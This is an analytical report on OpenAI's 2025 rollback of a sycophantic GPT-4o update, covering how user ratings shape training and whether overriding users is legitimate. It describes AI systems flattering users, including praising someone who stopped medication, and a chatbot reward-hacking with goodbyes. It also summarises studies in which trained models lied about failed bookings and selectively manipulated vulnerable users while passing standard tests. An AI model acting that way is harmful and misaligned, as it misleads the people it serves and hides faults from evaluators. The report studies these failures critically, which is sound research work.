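# When developers may override what chatbot users approved: the GPT-4o sycophancy rollback of 2025

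## What happened to the April 2025 update of GPT-4o

In the spring of 2025, GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on what went wrong that April. On April 25, OpenAI finished releasing an update to the model. The small number of users who had tried the new version in advance had seemed to like it. On April 28, OpenAI began to roll it back because the model flattered people and praised bad ideas. Researchers call this fault sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when this is not warranted.

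The case matters because OpenAI had signs before launch that users in the trial preferred the update. In this report, aggregate approval means the combined favorable signals of many users, such as thumbs-up rates, side-by-side preferences and return visits. A developer makes an override when it withholds, changes or withdraws model behavior that had aggregate approval. Deciding when an override is legitimate starts with establishing who approved of what, and when.

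Evidence about the update comes from OpenAI and from The New York Times, and the two do not always agree. OpenAI published its own explanations within about a week of the launch. Seven months later, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on the newspaper's interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval, and others spoke anonymously because they feared losing their jobs.

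### How OpenAI made and checked an update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem dated May 2, gives the fullest public description of the process. OpenAI had added GPT-4o to ChatGPT a year earlier and had since released five major updates to its personality and helpfulness. To make such an update, OpenAI takes a base model, which has already learned to continue text by training on a huge amount of writing, and gives it a new round of post-training, the stage that makes it behave like an assistant.

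Post-training begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. Reinforcement learning comes next. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the training system gives each one a score, called a reward signal. The system then adjusts the model slightly to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

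OpenAI uses several reward signals at once to measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it fits the Model Spec, OpenAI's published statement of how its models are meant to behave. These aims can conflict. For example, honest criticism of a bad poem may fit the Model Spec but still get a thumbs-down from the user. How the model behaves at the end of training depends on which signals the engineers choose and how much weight they give each one. OpenAI conceded that defining the right set is difficult.

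An update also combines many small changes that engineers first test separately. The April update included changes involving user feedback, memory (ChatGPT's use of what it has stored from earlier conversations) and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic, partly through a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks.

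Before release, a candidate went through four kinds of check. Offline evaluations are sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality, which OpenAI runs without live users and treats as a proxy for usefulness. In expert testing, which is less structured, experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk with the candidate at length and judge how it feels to use. Staff call these sessions "vibe checks", and OpenAI says they are meant to catch what automated evaluations and user trials might miss. Safety evaluations mainly test for direct harm that a malicious user could do with the model, and also cover its answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health.

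The remaining check was an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and others the old one to compare their reactions. OpenAI ran it on a small number of users and looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, choices between side-by-side answers, and patterns of use.

In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), Lambert, a researcher who writes about this kind of training, estimated that all of this adds up to something like hundreds of separate signals before a release. None of them measured sycophancy. OpenAI admitted that it had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although its Model Spec already included the instruction "don't be sycophantic" (quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, 2025). Hill and Valentino-DeVries point out that Anthropic, a rival company, had developed such a test in 2022.

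OpenAI described its safety evaluations as "blocking", meaning that a failure could stop a launch, but they focused mostly on misuse by people with bad intentions. A flattering chatbot harms people who mean no harm. Their protection depended on the vibe checks, and a bad result there did not by itself stop a launch.

### The launch of HH

OpenAI's postmortem describes one candidate update, but employees who spoke to the Times described many, each with a slightly different training recipe. They said engineers chose the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, then gave those to some users in A/B tests. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the responses of one version, called HH internally, and were more likely to come back to it daily. By then, the product team considered return visits an important measure.

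Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then did its vibe check of HH. A team member said that HH "felt off". It did too much to keep conversations going, and it validated the user in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

OpenAI's account of the testing is milder. It says that some expert testers found the behavior "slightly" off, that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in the hands-on testing. It is just possible that both accounts are true. A discussion on Slack may never have made it into a formal test report, and OpenAI did acknowledge that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time. But the accounts leave different impressions of what the decision-makers knew. If testers had named sycophancy, which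 OpenAI's own Model Spec forbids, the company had a specific reason to weigh against its numbers, rather than only a vague unease. The evidence that they named it comes from employees whom the article does not identify, though three of them agree on the Slack channel. OpenAI, however, had an interest in describing the warning as faint.

According to both accounts, OpenAI considered whether its testers' subjective doubts alone were enough reason to hold back an update that had done well in evaluations and A/B tests. It decided to launch, citing the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers had noticed a problem that its other measurements had missed.

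Outside observers mostly identified the same mistake. The software developer and blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest miss was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. Lambert was more forgiving. He argued that engineers and researchers are trained to trust what they can measure over a gut feeling, and that having so many numbers makes it easy to believe they are complete. Models that feel strange are also common in the field, and it is often hard to say what is wrong with one. Nobody outside the company knows who made the decision. Three months later, Georgetown Law listed the approval process and who authorized the release among its open questions.

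The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and reached everyone on Friday, April 25. OpenAI told users in its *Model Release Notes* that GPT-4o now handled memories and scientific problems better, and that it had made "subtle changes to the way it responds". The company did not mention its testers' doubts. Sam Altman, the chief executive, announced on the social network X that the update had improved "both intelligence and personality".

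### Four days in April

Users noticed the new personality at once. One Reddit user posted a plan to sell excrement on a stick as a novelty gift. In the reply that Willison (2025) reproduced, ChatGPT called the idea "absolutely brilliant" and then "genius". According to the post's title, ChatGPT also recommended investing $30,000 in it.

Another example is more serious. A user wrote that they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. According to Georgetown Law, the model's answer began, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." It is unclear whether the user was describing a real situation or testing the model, and many of the prompts circulating that weekend were plainly tests. This matters less for judging the model than it might seem, because ChatGPT could not distinguish a test from a real situation either.

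On April 25, an X user wrote that the model had been feeling "very yes-man like lately", and OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, agreed and promised a fix, according to The Star's *Sam Altman admitted that ChatGPT has become 'annoying.' Here's why* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that Altman conceded within the first day or so of the update that the new version "glazes too much", slang for overpraising. Dozens of people shared overly flattering replies on Reddit's ChatGPT forum, and by the end of the week, according to Fortune (2025), users had flooded social media with examples.

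OpenAI says that it monitored early usage and internal signals, including user feedback, for the two days after launch, and that by Sunday, April 27, the model's behavior was clearly not meeting its expectations. Altman wrote on X that day that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", though he said parts of it were very good. Fortune printed the post in full.

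Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation. Willison (2025) published the old and new wording, which an outsider had extracted from the chatbot. OpenAI had replaced an instruction to match the user's "vibe" and tone with one to be direct and avoid "ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, at first blamed the original prompt for the problem. OpenAI later confirmed that the line about the user's vibe had not been the cause and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround.

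Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive quoted by The Decoder, argued that once training has made a model sycophantic, the tendency sits in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no instruction can switch it off. If he was right, a new prompt could not have fully fixed the problem. That left a rollback, in which a developer replaces a released version with an earlier one. OpenAI started it on Monday, April 28, and it took around 24 hours. Free users got the older model first, and paying customers followed on Tuesday. Also on Monday, the ChatGPT teams gathered in San Francisco, in what Hill and Valentino-DeVries call an impromptu war room, to work out what had gone wrong.

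The rollback returned users to the version OpenAI had released in late March, known inside the company as GG. OpenAI had introduced it as more intuitive, creative and collaborative, and had reported that it seemed to early testers to better understand what people meant. After the rollback, OpenAI described it as having "more balanced behavior".

Altman's Sunday post does not quite fit that description, because it criticized the last *couple* of updates. OpenAI's release notes list no other GPT-4o update between March 27 and April 25, so the post appears to cover GG as well as HH, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries state that GG was one of the sycophantic versions. They explain that OpenAI went no further back because it did not want to lose the March update's gains in mathematics, science and coding. OpenAI thus reduced the flattery only as far as it could while keeping those gains, moving users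 from a very flattering model to a less flattering one that its chief executive had just called annoying.

### Was the rollback an override?

On April 24, OpenAI released the update because users had rated it favorably, even though experts were uneasy about it. By April 28, it was removing the update. It is not obvious that this rollback overrode anyone, though it is easy to see it as the only override of the two decisions and ask whether it was justified.

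By that Sunday OpenAI had heard from two groups of users, neither of which could stand for all users. People in the A/B test had clicked, compared answers and come back the next day, probably without thinking much about the model's character. People on X and Reddit had written out objections, often with screenshots. Hill and Valentino-DeVries call them OpenAI's "most vocal users", and people who choose to complain in public may not resemble everyone else. The A/B group was small and had used the model before anyone was pointing out its faults.

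Figures from after the launch would do much to show whether OpenAI overrode its users. If thumbs-up rates and daily returns stayed high across ChatGPT that weekend while a loud minority complained, OpenAI withdrew an update that did well on most of the available signals, and "override" is the right word. If the ratings sank once everyone had the model, OpenAI followed the ratings, using a later and far larger sample. OpenAI wrote that it had monitored these signals, but neither of its two posts gives the results or the size of HH's lead in the A/B test. In its first statement, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. That may well be correct, but three days of use could hardly have shown it.

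Lambert reports that a surprising number of respected figures in AI thought OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and reversed course only because of the reaction. He disagrees and sees a simple error in training and evaluation. His view of the motive seems better supported, because OpenAI had published a rule against the behavior it released. Even so, the complaints may have been decisive. OpenAI already knew of its testers' doubts on April 24 but went ahead with the launch. By April 27, it had also seen two days of real use and faced a great deal of public embarrassment.

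A company can respond to complaints without obeying the people who make them. If it counts them as votes, a few thousand complaints weigh little against hundreds of millions of users. But it can also treat them as evidence of a fault. A screenshot of ChatGPT congratulating a person who has stopped taking medication is such evidence, however many other users clicked thumbs-up. OpenAI's wording suggests that it treated complaints more as evidence than as votes. It measured the model against "our expectations", and it wrote that user feedback is critical but that interpreting it correctly is "ultimately our responsibility".

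OpenAI would have overridden its users most clearly if it had held HH back on April 24. It would have been acting on its experts' judgment against the ratings, with no outcry to point to and no second group of users to side with. By saying the launch was the wrong call, OpenAI in effect conceded that it should have done this, and it has since committed to blocking launches on such grounds even when A/B tests look good. Whether such overrides are legitimate therefore remains a question, however one classifies the rollback.

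There are three competing interpretations of OpenAI's decision to roll back the update. The first is that it was paternalism, which means interfering with a person, or replacing their judgment, without their consent and for their own good. On this view, users had shown what they liked, and OpenAI decided that they should not have it. The second is that it was stewardship, which means exercising judgment on behalf of people to whom one is answerable for the result. In this reading, OpenAI had to answer for what its model did to its users, and it acted for them. The third is that there was nothing to override, because the ratings never carried a mandate, which is authority to act that people give by answering a question they understood to be a decision.

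## Finding out what the ratings recorded

Which of these interpretations fits depends on what users had told OpenAI. The claim that "users preferred HH" rests on several signals, and users did something different to produce each one. Anyone judging an override should start by writing down, for each signal, what question the user was answering, when they answered it and what they could not see at the time.

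### Three signals and the questions behind them

| Signal | Question the user answers | When they answer | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up | Did I like this reply? | Just after reading it, usually before acting on it | How a franker reply would have read; whether the advice will work |
| Side-by-side choice | Which of these two replies do I prefer? | While reading both, in the middle of some other task | Any third reply; how either style would wear over weeks |
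| Return visit | None; the user just opens ChatGPT again | A day or more later | How the other version would have treated them |

Users give a thumbs-up so early that it may reflect little more than how the reply felt to read. Someone who asks whether to quit a job and sell candles, and is told the plan is brave, rates that reply before quitting. The developer also cannot tell whether they clicked because the reply was kind, clear, quick or correct.

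Meta has published more than OpenAI about what such clicks reflect. Users of its chatbot can leave a heart on a reply, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines when they do. Hearts clustered in emotional conversations, recommendations and personal writing, and people often left them as a friendly way to end a chat. Replies containing the word "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to get one. The researchers trained a model to predict hearts, but it was poor at telling factual replies from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals.

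Hearts did correlate with retention, though. New users whose rate of hearts on the first day was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase in thumbs-up went with 5% higher odds, and a similar increase in thumbs-down went with 7% lower odds. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both click more and stay longer.

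A side-by-side choice is better evidence, because the user compares two answers to the same prompt at the same time. But the user can choose only between the replies the developer offers, so if both flatter, the choice does not show a preference for flattery. A single comparison also cannot show how users will react to a style they see repeatedly, which may be part of the reason HH did well in the trial and then irritated so many people within a weekend.

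Of the three signals, only the return visit comes late enough to reflect how the advice turned out. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) treats daily, weekly or monthly returns as a sign that the product is "useful enough to come back to", and contrasts them with time spent and clicks. That is a reasonable guess about many visits, but nobody asked users why they returned, and people also come back for the company, for the praise, or because yesterday's advice has caused a new problem.

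Users also complain in words, which convey much more than a click. Researchers disagree about how useful these complaints are for training. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that the content of users' feedback helped models with short questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the problem is how researchers measured the benefit. They took complaints and corrections from real chat logs and had models revise the original replies with and without seeing this feedback. A large model fixed the problem in 89% of cases with the feedback and 70% without it, and a small model in 53% and 26%. Yet when only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem, an automated judge preferred that revision in just 34% of cases for the large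 model and 54% for the small one.

The resolution rates are rough, because human and automated graders agreed only weakly on whether a reply had met a real complaint. The team had also discarded complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as wanting a pasta recipe to be vegan, which left about 48% of them. Even so, the experiment is a good reason not to dismiss users' complaints as noise, though it didn't test praise. OpenAI similarly wrote that a thumbs-down "usually means something went wrong", but it gave no such rule for a thumbs-up.

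### How clicks on single replies become a personality

A rating is a reaction to one reply, but it can affect other replies once a developer uses it to train a model. OpenAI has not explained exactly how it turned thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into a reward signal, but Meta's method shows one way to do it. Han and colleagues collected a million replies, a tenth of which had received a heart. They trained a reward model, a program that estimates how likely a reply is to get a heart, and used its estimates as scores while training the chatbot.

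The reward model scores replies that nobody has rated, including replies to the majority of users, who never rate anything. If enough people liked encouragement about their poems, the chatbot may learn to encourage people about their business plans too.

Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze this using a standard idealized description of the process:

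new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β stands for how strongly training pushes the model toward high rewards. Suppose a model starts out equally likely to give a candid reply or a flattering one, and the flattering reply's reward is 0.05 higher. The model then flatters 73% of the time if β is 20, and more than 99% of the time if β is 100. The users' preference is the same in both cases, so the increase comes only from the developer's stronger training.

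Shapira and colleagues proved that, under light training pressure, agreement with a user's false belief increases when agreeing replies receive a higher average reward than correcting ones. To check how common this is, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies for each question in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first one, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring reply from ever larger batches made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Training on human preferences therefore pushes only some answers toward flattery, depending largely on what people ask.

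They also conjecture that the effect is stronger when the person who rates a reply also wrote the prompt. A user who believes something false is likely to prefer a reply that agrees, while an independent rater may not share the mistake. ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings come from users judging replies to their own prompts. The idea is plausible, but they did not test it.

### The weight that nobody voted on

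An invented example shows how much can depend on the weight that a developer gives to user ratings. Suppose a primary score measures accuracy and helpfulness, a user score predicts thumbs-up, and

reward = w_p × primary score + w_u × user score

where the two weights sum to 1. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the primary measure and 0.5 with users. A flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.8. The candid reply's reward is then 0.8 − 0.3w_u, and the flattering reply's is 0.6 + 0.2w_u. They are equal when w_u is 0.4.

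The candid reply scores higher at a user weight of 0.3 (0.71 to 0.66), and the flattering one scores higher at 0.5 (0.70 to 0.65), even though the users, their clicks and the two replies are the same in both cases. The order switches at a weight of 0.4. The developer, not the users, chose the weight and therefore which reply training would reward.

The example also shows how changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Say the user weight starts at 0.3 and engineers test two changes that each raise it by 0.06. Either change alone brings the weight to 0.36, and the candid reply still wins, but both together bring it to 0.42, and the candid reply loses. A process like this would fit OpenAI's account of the April update, in which each change had looked beneficial on its own.

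Han and colleagues ran something close to this experiment on real users. They trained three versions of a chatbot with the same weights for helpfulness and safety but a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for predicted hearts. They compared the versions in a live A/B test, with at least a million prompts for each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
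|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The versions trained on hearts were more cheerful and asked about half as many follow-up questions. When hearts were weighted most heavily, the chatbot sometimes ended conversations for no reason. One user typed gibberish several times and got an affectionate goodbye each time. The model had learned that goodbyes tend to get hearts. Researchers call this reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score was meant to measure.

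This version scored highest of the three on hearts, but the researchers thought the middle one struck a healthier balance. The 28% gain was also small in absolute terms, from 100 hearts per 100,000 replies to 128. The chatbot's treatment of all users can therefore change a lot even when the number of hearts changes little.

Users would still influence a model if developers removed their ratings from training. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users* argues that a company that picks updates by A/B test is implicitly optimizing its models to keep users, whatever signals it trained them on. This happens when engineers make several candidates and keep the one that brings the most people back.

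User approval was used both to train HH and to evaluate it in the A/B test, so the test was a weak independent check. If users' clicks rewarded flattery during training, users would probably reward it again in the test.

### Did the thumbs signal cause the flattery?

OpenAI believed that the combined changes, including the thumbs signal, had weakened the primary reward signal that had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis by teams at the company, who examined the ingredients of HH and found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked.

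"Weakened the primary signal" and "weighted liked exchanges too heavily" can describe the same change if the weights sum to a fixed total, because giving more weight to users' clicks then leaves less for everything else. The two explanations differ on whether memory, fresher data and the other changes also mattered. OpenAI could test this by retraining HH without the thumbs signal, then without each of the other changes in turn, and comparing the results. Neither account mentions such a test.

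GG, the March version, was already sycophantic, so the new signal introduced in April can explain at most why HH was worse. Older feedback may have contributed to GG's sycophancy, since OpenAI had described thumbs data as one of the ways it normally teaches its models, but the cause may have been something else.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, give a reason to look at earlier stages of training. They studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three families of small models whose makers had published the training recipes and saved a copy of the model after each stage. They tested these copies for three kinds of sycophancy: abandoning a correct answer when the user objects, echoing the user's opinions, and giving advice that protects the user's self-image.

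Most of the sycophancy was present before preference training, the stage in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies. After supervised fine-tuning alone, every model had at least 92% of the sycophancy score it would have after preference training. In nine comparisons, covering three models on three tests, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by 4.2 percentage points on average, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. One of the largest increases came after preference training, when OLMo 3 learned from tasks that could be checked automatically. Its tendency to echo opinions rose by 11.7 points, although that stage used no human preferences.

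Preference data still seem to have pushed the models toward sycophancy. In all three model families, the preferred replies showed more of an internal pattern that Yang and colleagues associate with sycophancy than the rejected replies did. But the fine-tuning data showed the pattern at similar average levels, and there were 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples.

This is good evidence against assuming that every flattering chatbot learned to flatter from users' ratings, but it does not establish what happened to GPT-4o. The models in the study have 3 to 8 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and larger models may behave differently. They also learned from prepared pairs of replies, whereas ChatGPT's ratings came from people reacting to answers about their own lives. If Shapira and colleagues are right about people who rate replies to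 their own prompts, ratings from live users could favor flattery more strongly. A weak effect under one training method is also poor evidence about the effect under another that gives user approval a much larger weight.

Frontier models that had already gone through preference training wrote a sizable portion of the fine-tuning data. Some of the sycophancy that Yang and colleagues found at the earlier stage may therefore have come from those models, which people had already rated.

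The finding matters for deciding who is to blame. Hill and Valentino-DeVries sum up OpenAI's diagnosis as "Clearly, users liked flattery too much", which makes users the source of the problem. Yang and colleagues object to this kind of explanation because developers choose the training data and tend to benefit when a flattering model keeps people engaged. Their objection holds even if the thumbs signal was the main cause in April, because OpenAI invited users to click on replies they liked, chose to train on those clicks, and decided how much they should count.

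### What an average can hide

A rise in overall approval can also come from a small group of users whom the model treats differently from everyone else. Williams, Carroll and colleagues demonstrated this months before the GPT-4o incident in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model already trained to behave safely, and repeatedly trained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from other language models playing the part of users.

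The researchers built four settings. In one, users confided in a therapy chatbot about temptations such as drugs and liked replies that supported what they wanted to do, so the model learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed where the user could not see it, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In the other two, it learned to agree with extreme political views and to nudge people who were unsure about a harmful act into trying it.

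In these first experiments, every simulated user rewarded bad behavior, which is unrealistic. The team therefore repeated the therapy experiment with only a small share of such users, whom they called "gameable". Background notes described these users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and everyone else as independent. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognize them and encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, it looked no worse than before the training.

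Attempts to fix the problem did not work well. Mixing safety examples into the training data improved the model's scores on the standard tests but had little effect on the harmful behavior, even when those examples made up as much as three quarters of the data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often helped, but in the booking setting, the trained model stopped lying about the booking and began talking users out of making one.

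Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will rate its reply, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. But a user's messages contain clues about that user, and ChatGPT's memory adds more. OpenAI acknowledged that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Nobody has shown that HH singled out vulnerable people.

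Later work has partly confirmed the 2024 results. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, adapted three of the settings and trained 11 models of up to 14 billion parameters, using a different training method and making half of the users gameable. Some of the models again learned to exploit these users selectively. Larger models did so less as therapy chatbots but more as general assistants giving advice or answering political questions. When the researchers told the advice-giving models that they were therapists, the link between size and exploitation disappeared. ChatGPT is a general assistant, so the less reassuring results for general assistants are more relevant to it, although nobody knows whether they extend to models as large as GPT-4o.

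Both teams used simulated users. Williams and colleagues thought that using real people would be costly and might be unethical in settings like these. Simulation may exaggerate the problem. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the chatbots they talked to, whereas human users were less sycophantic than the chatbots. Simulated users who are that agreeable may also be too easy to please. Meta's experiment used real people, and the largest gains in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and companionship. But Han and colleagues sorted the results by type of conversation, not by how vulnerable the user was, so their experiment cannot confirm the targeting of vulnerable users.

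The possibility still affects how a developer should read an A/B test. Suppose an update gives 98 out of 100 users the same replies as before and tells the other two whatever they want to hear. Those two click thumbs-up more often and come back more often, so both averages rise and no metric gets worse. To notice the problem, someone at the company has to find out which users account for the improvement and read what the model wrote to them.

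## Checking whether approval matches benefit

Even when a developer knows which users liked an update and what the model told them, it still has to find out whether the update helped them. People sometimes like what is bad for them, and an override is easier to defend when they do. But a developer that dislikes something users like can also convince itself that it is bad for them.

### Two ways to approve of the wrong thing

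*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl held salad, refilling it would probably be fine. A host who watches only how fast the food disappears cannot tell the two cases apart.

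Their mathematical model gives each user of an online platform an impulsive self and a considered self. The user looks at items, such as posts or videos, one at a time. When an item hooks the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Otherwise the considered self decides whether to stay. It also decides whether to visit the platform in the first place.

While the considered self is still interested, an item is worth v to it on average. W is what the user would gain by spending the same time on something else. After each item, the considered self wants to go on with probability q, and the impulsive self is hooked with probability p. This gives

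items per visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit per visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

In each formula, the first term covers the part of the visit that the considered self wants. The second covers the part after it has had enough, when the user gains nothing and loses W on every item. With v at 3 and W at 1, the formulas give these results:

| Version of the platform | q | p | Items per visit | Benefit per visit |
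|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1/2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Interesting for longer | 2/3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Harder to put down | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| Very hard to put down | 1/2 | 4/5 | 6 | 0 |

Making the platform interesting for longer and making it harder to put down both lengthen a visit from two items to three. The first change raises the benefit by half and the second cuts it by a quarter, but an A/B test that counted items would show the same improvement for both. If the platform became even harder to put down than in the last row, users would stop coming, so engagement is highest just before that point.

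OpenAI's A/B test was more informative than a count of items because it also covered return visits. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the considered self decides whether to visit, so people who keep coming back think it is worthwhile. They therefore suggest tracking how many people come as well as how long they stay. By that standard, the higher rate of daily returns to HH counts in its favor.

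However, the argument assumes that users can judge accurately what a visit is worth, and flattery interferes with that judgment. Someone eating chips knows what they are eating, but someone told that a weak business plan is brilliant may come back on reflection rather than impulse, because they mistakenly think they are getting good advice.

A developer therefore needs a test that detects approval based on false beliefs as well as on impulse. One possible test is reflective endorsement, meaning approval that a person would still give after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Using it involves a value judgment that people's informed second thoughts should count for more than their first reactions. Kleinberg and colleagues make a similar judgment when they treat the considered self's preferences as the person's "actual" preferences. Under this test, though, users still decide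 what they want. If people learn that a chatbot praises everyone, think about it and still want the praise, their approval passes the test, even if researchers wish they wanted something else.

### What a single conversation does

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans to test how sycophancy affects people who are in conflict with someone. They registered their analysis plans in advance and reported the results in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*.

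In the first two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had taken the poster's side. Each participant read a reply that either endorsed the poster's behavior or agreed with the forum users. In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it in an eight-turn live chat. The researchers had instructed the chatbot either to endorse the participant's behavior or to disapprove of it.

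| Effect of the endorsing replies | First experiment | Second experiment | Live chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +62% | +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the conflict | −28% | −21% | −10% |

In the live chats, these changes were about 1 point and half a point, respectively, on a 7-point scale. In letters to the other person in the dispute, three quarters of participants who had received a disapproving reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with half of those who had received an endorsing one. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the model more, and in the live chats they were 13% more inclined to use it again.

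Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that takes the user's side with one that takes the other side. They had no neutral version because people often understood "neutral" replies as approval. So it is unclear how much of the difference came from flattery making people surer of themselves and how much from criticism making them less sure.

It is also unclear how many participants in the live chats were in the wrong. The imagined disputes had an outside verdict, though only from Reddit. In the live chats, the chatbot had only the participant's account of a real dispute, and no outsider judged who was at fault. Any participant who had done nothing wrong would have been right to feel surer of their position and would have had no reason to apologize.

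Participants' descriptions of the chatbot are better evidence of error. They often called the sycophantic version "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it had only echoed their views, so they were mistaken about what kind of adviser they had. In the second experiment, sycophancy also had a stronger effect on people who thought the adviser more objective. Someone who likes a reply because they think it is impartial has not approved of flattery.

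However, candor does not always help people. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) tested four versions of GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One was instructed to put accuracy first, two were instructed to be sycophantic to different degrees, and a baseline had no special instructions. When a simulated user kept pushing for a wrong answer, the accurate version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the most sycophantic version 8.7%.

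The researchers then had 200 people discuss political questions, such as a ban on single-use plastics, with one of the four versions. Another 198 people used one of them for feedback on two emails they were writing. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. But the version they used made no significant difference to how often they changed their opinions or how good their final emails were. In the discussions, though, people who used the accurate version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinions than people who used the baseline.

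Naveed and Fain could have missed a modest benefit because only about 50 people used each version in each study. Writing an email to complain about the wrong headphones may also be too simple a task for flattery to do much harm. Still, a developer who makes a model franker should expect lower ratings and cannot assume that users will do better. More flattery does not always win more approval either, since people did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the baseline.

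### What three weeks do

Most people who confide in a chatbot do so more than once. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, ran five experiments with 3,075 people, including one that lasted three weeks. They instructed a November 2024 version of GPT-4o to support the user's views and compared it with a neutral chatbot that presented several perspectives without validating language.

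In the first experiments, people said they valued emotional support and recognition more from those close to them than from AI. The sycophantic chatbot gave them more of both than the neutral one did, but no more practical advice. After talking to it, people expected that being understood by a friend, partner or relative would take slightly more effort.

In the three-week experiment, 1,364 people either used no chatbot for the study or had 12 conversations with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging one. The sycophantic group consistently found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them than the neutral group. But they were less satisfied with their social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70. They did not spend less time with other people, and their general mood and intellectual humility (readiness to admit they might be wrong) were no different.

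A gap of 0.19 points is small. A random person from the neutral group would be more satisfied than a random person from the other group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. The researchers had listed social satisfaction in advance only as an exploratory measure. They had also chosen topics on which validation could do harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so the effect of everyday use may be smaller. Ibrahim and colleagues reply that small effects matter when hundreds of millions of people use these systems. That is true, but it also applies to the small pleasure people get from each conversation.

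It is also unclear whether the lower satisfaction score represents harm. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the chatbot. In the sycophantic group the gap was only 0.13 points, and this smaller gap statistically accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The chatbot may have led people to expect a kind of attention that no friend can provide, or some of them may have correctly noticed that their friends did not listen very well. A satisfaction score cannot distinguish between these two explanations.

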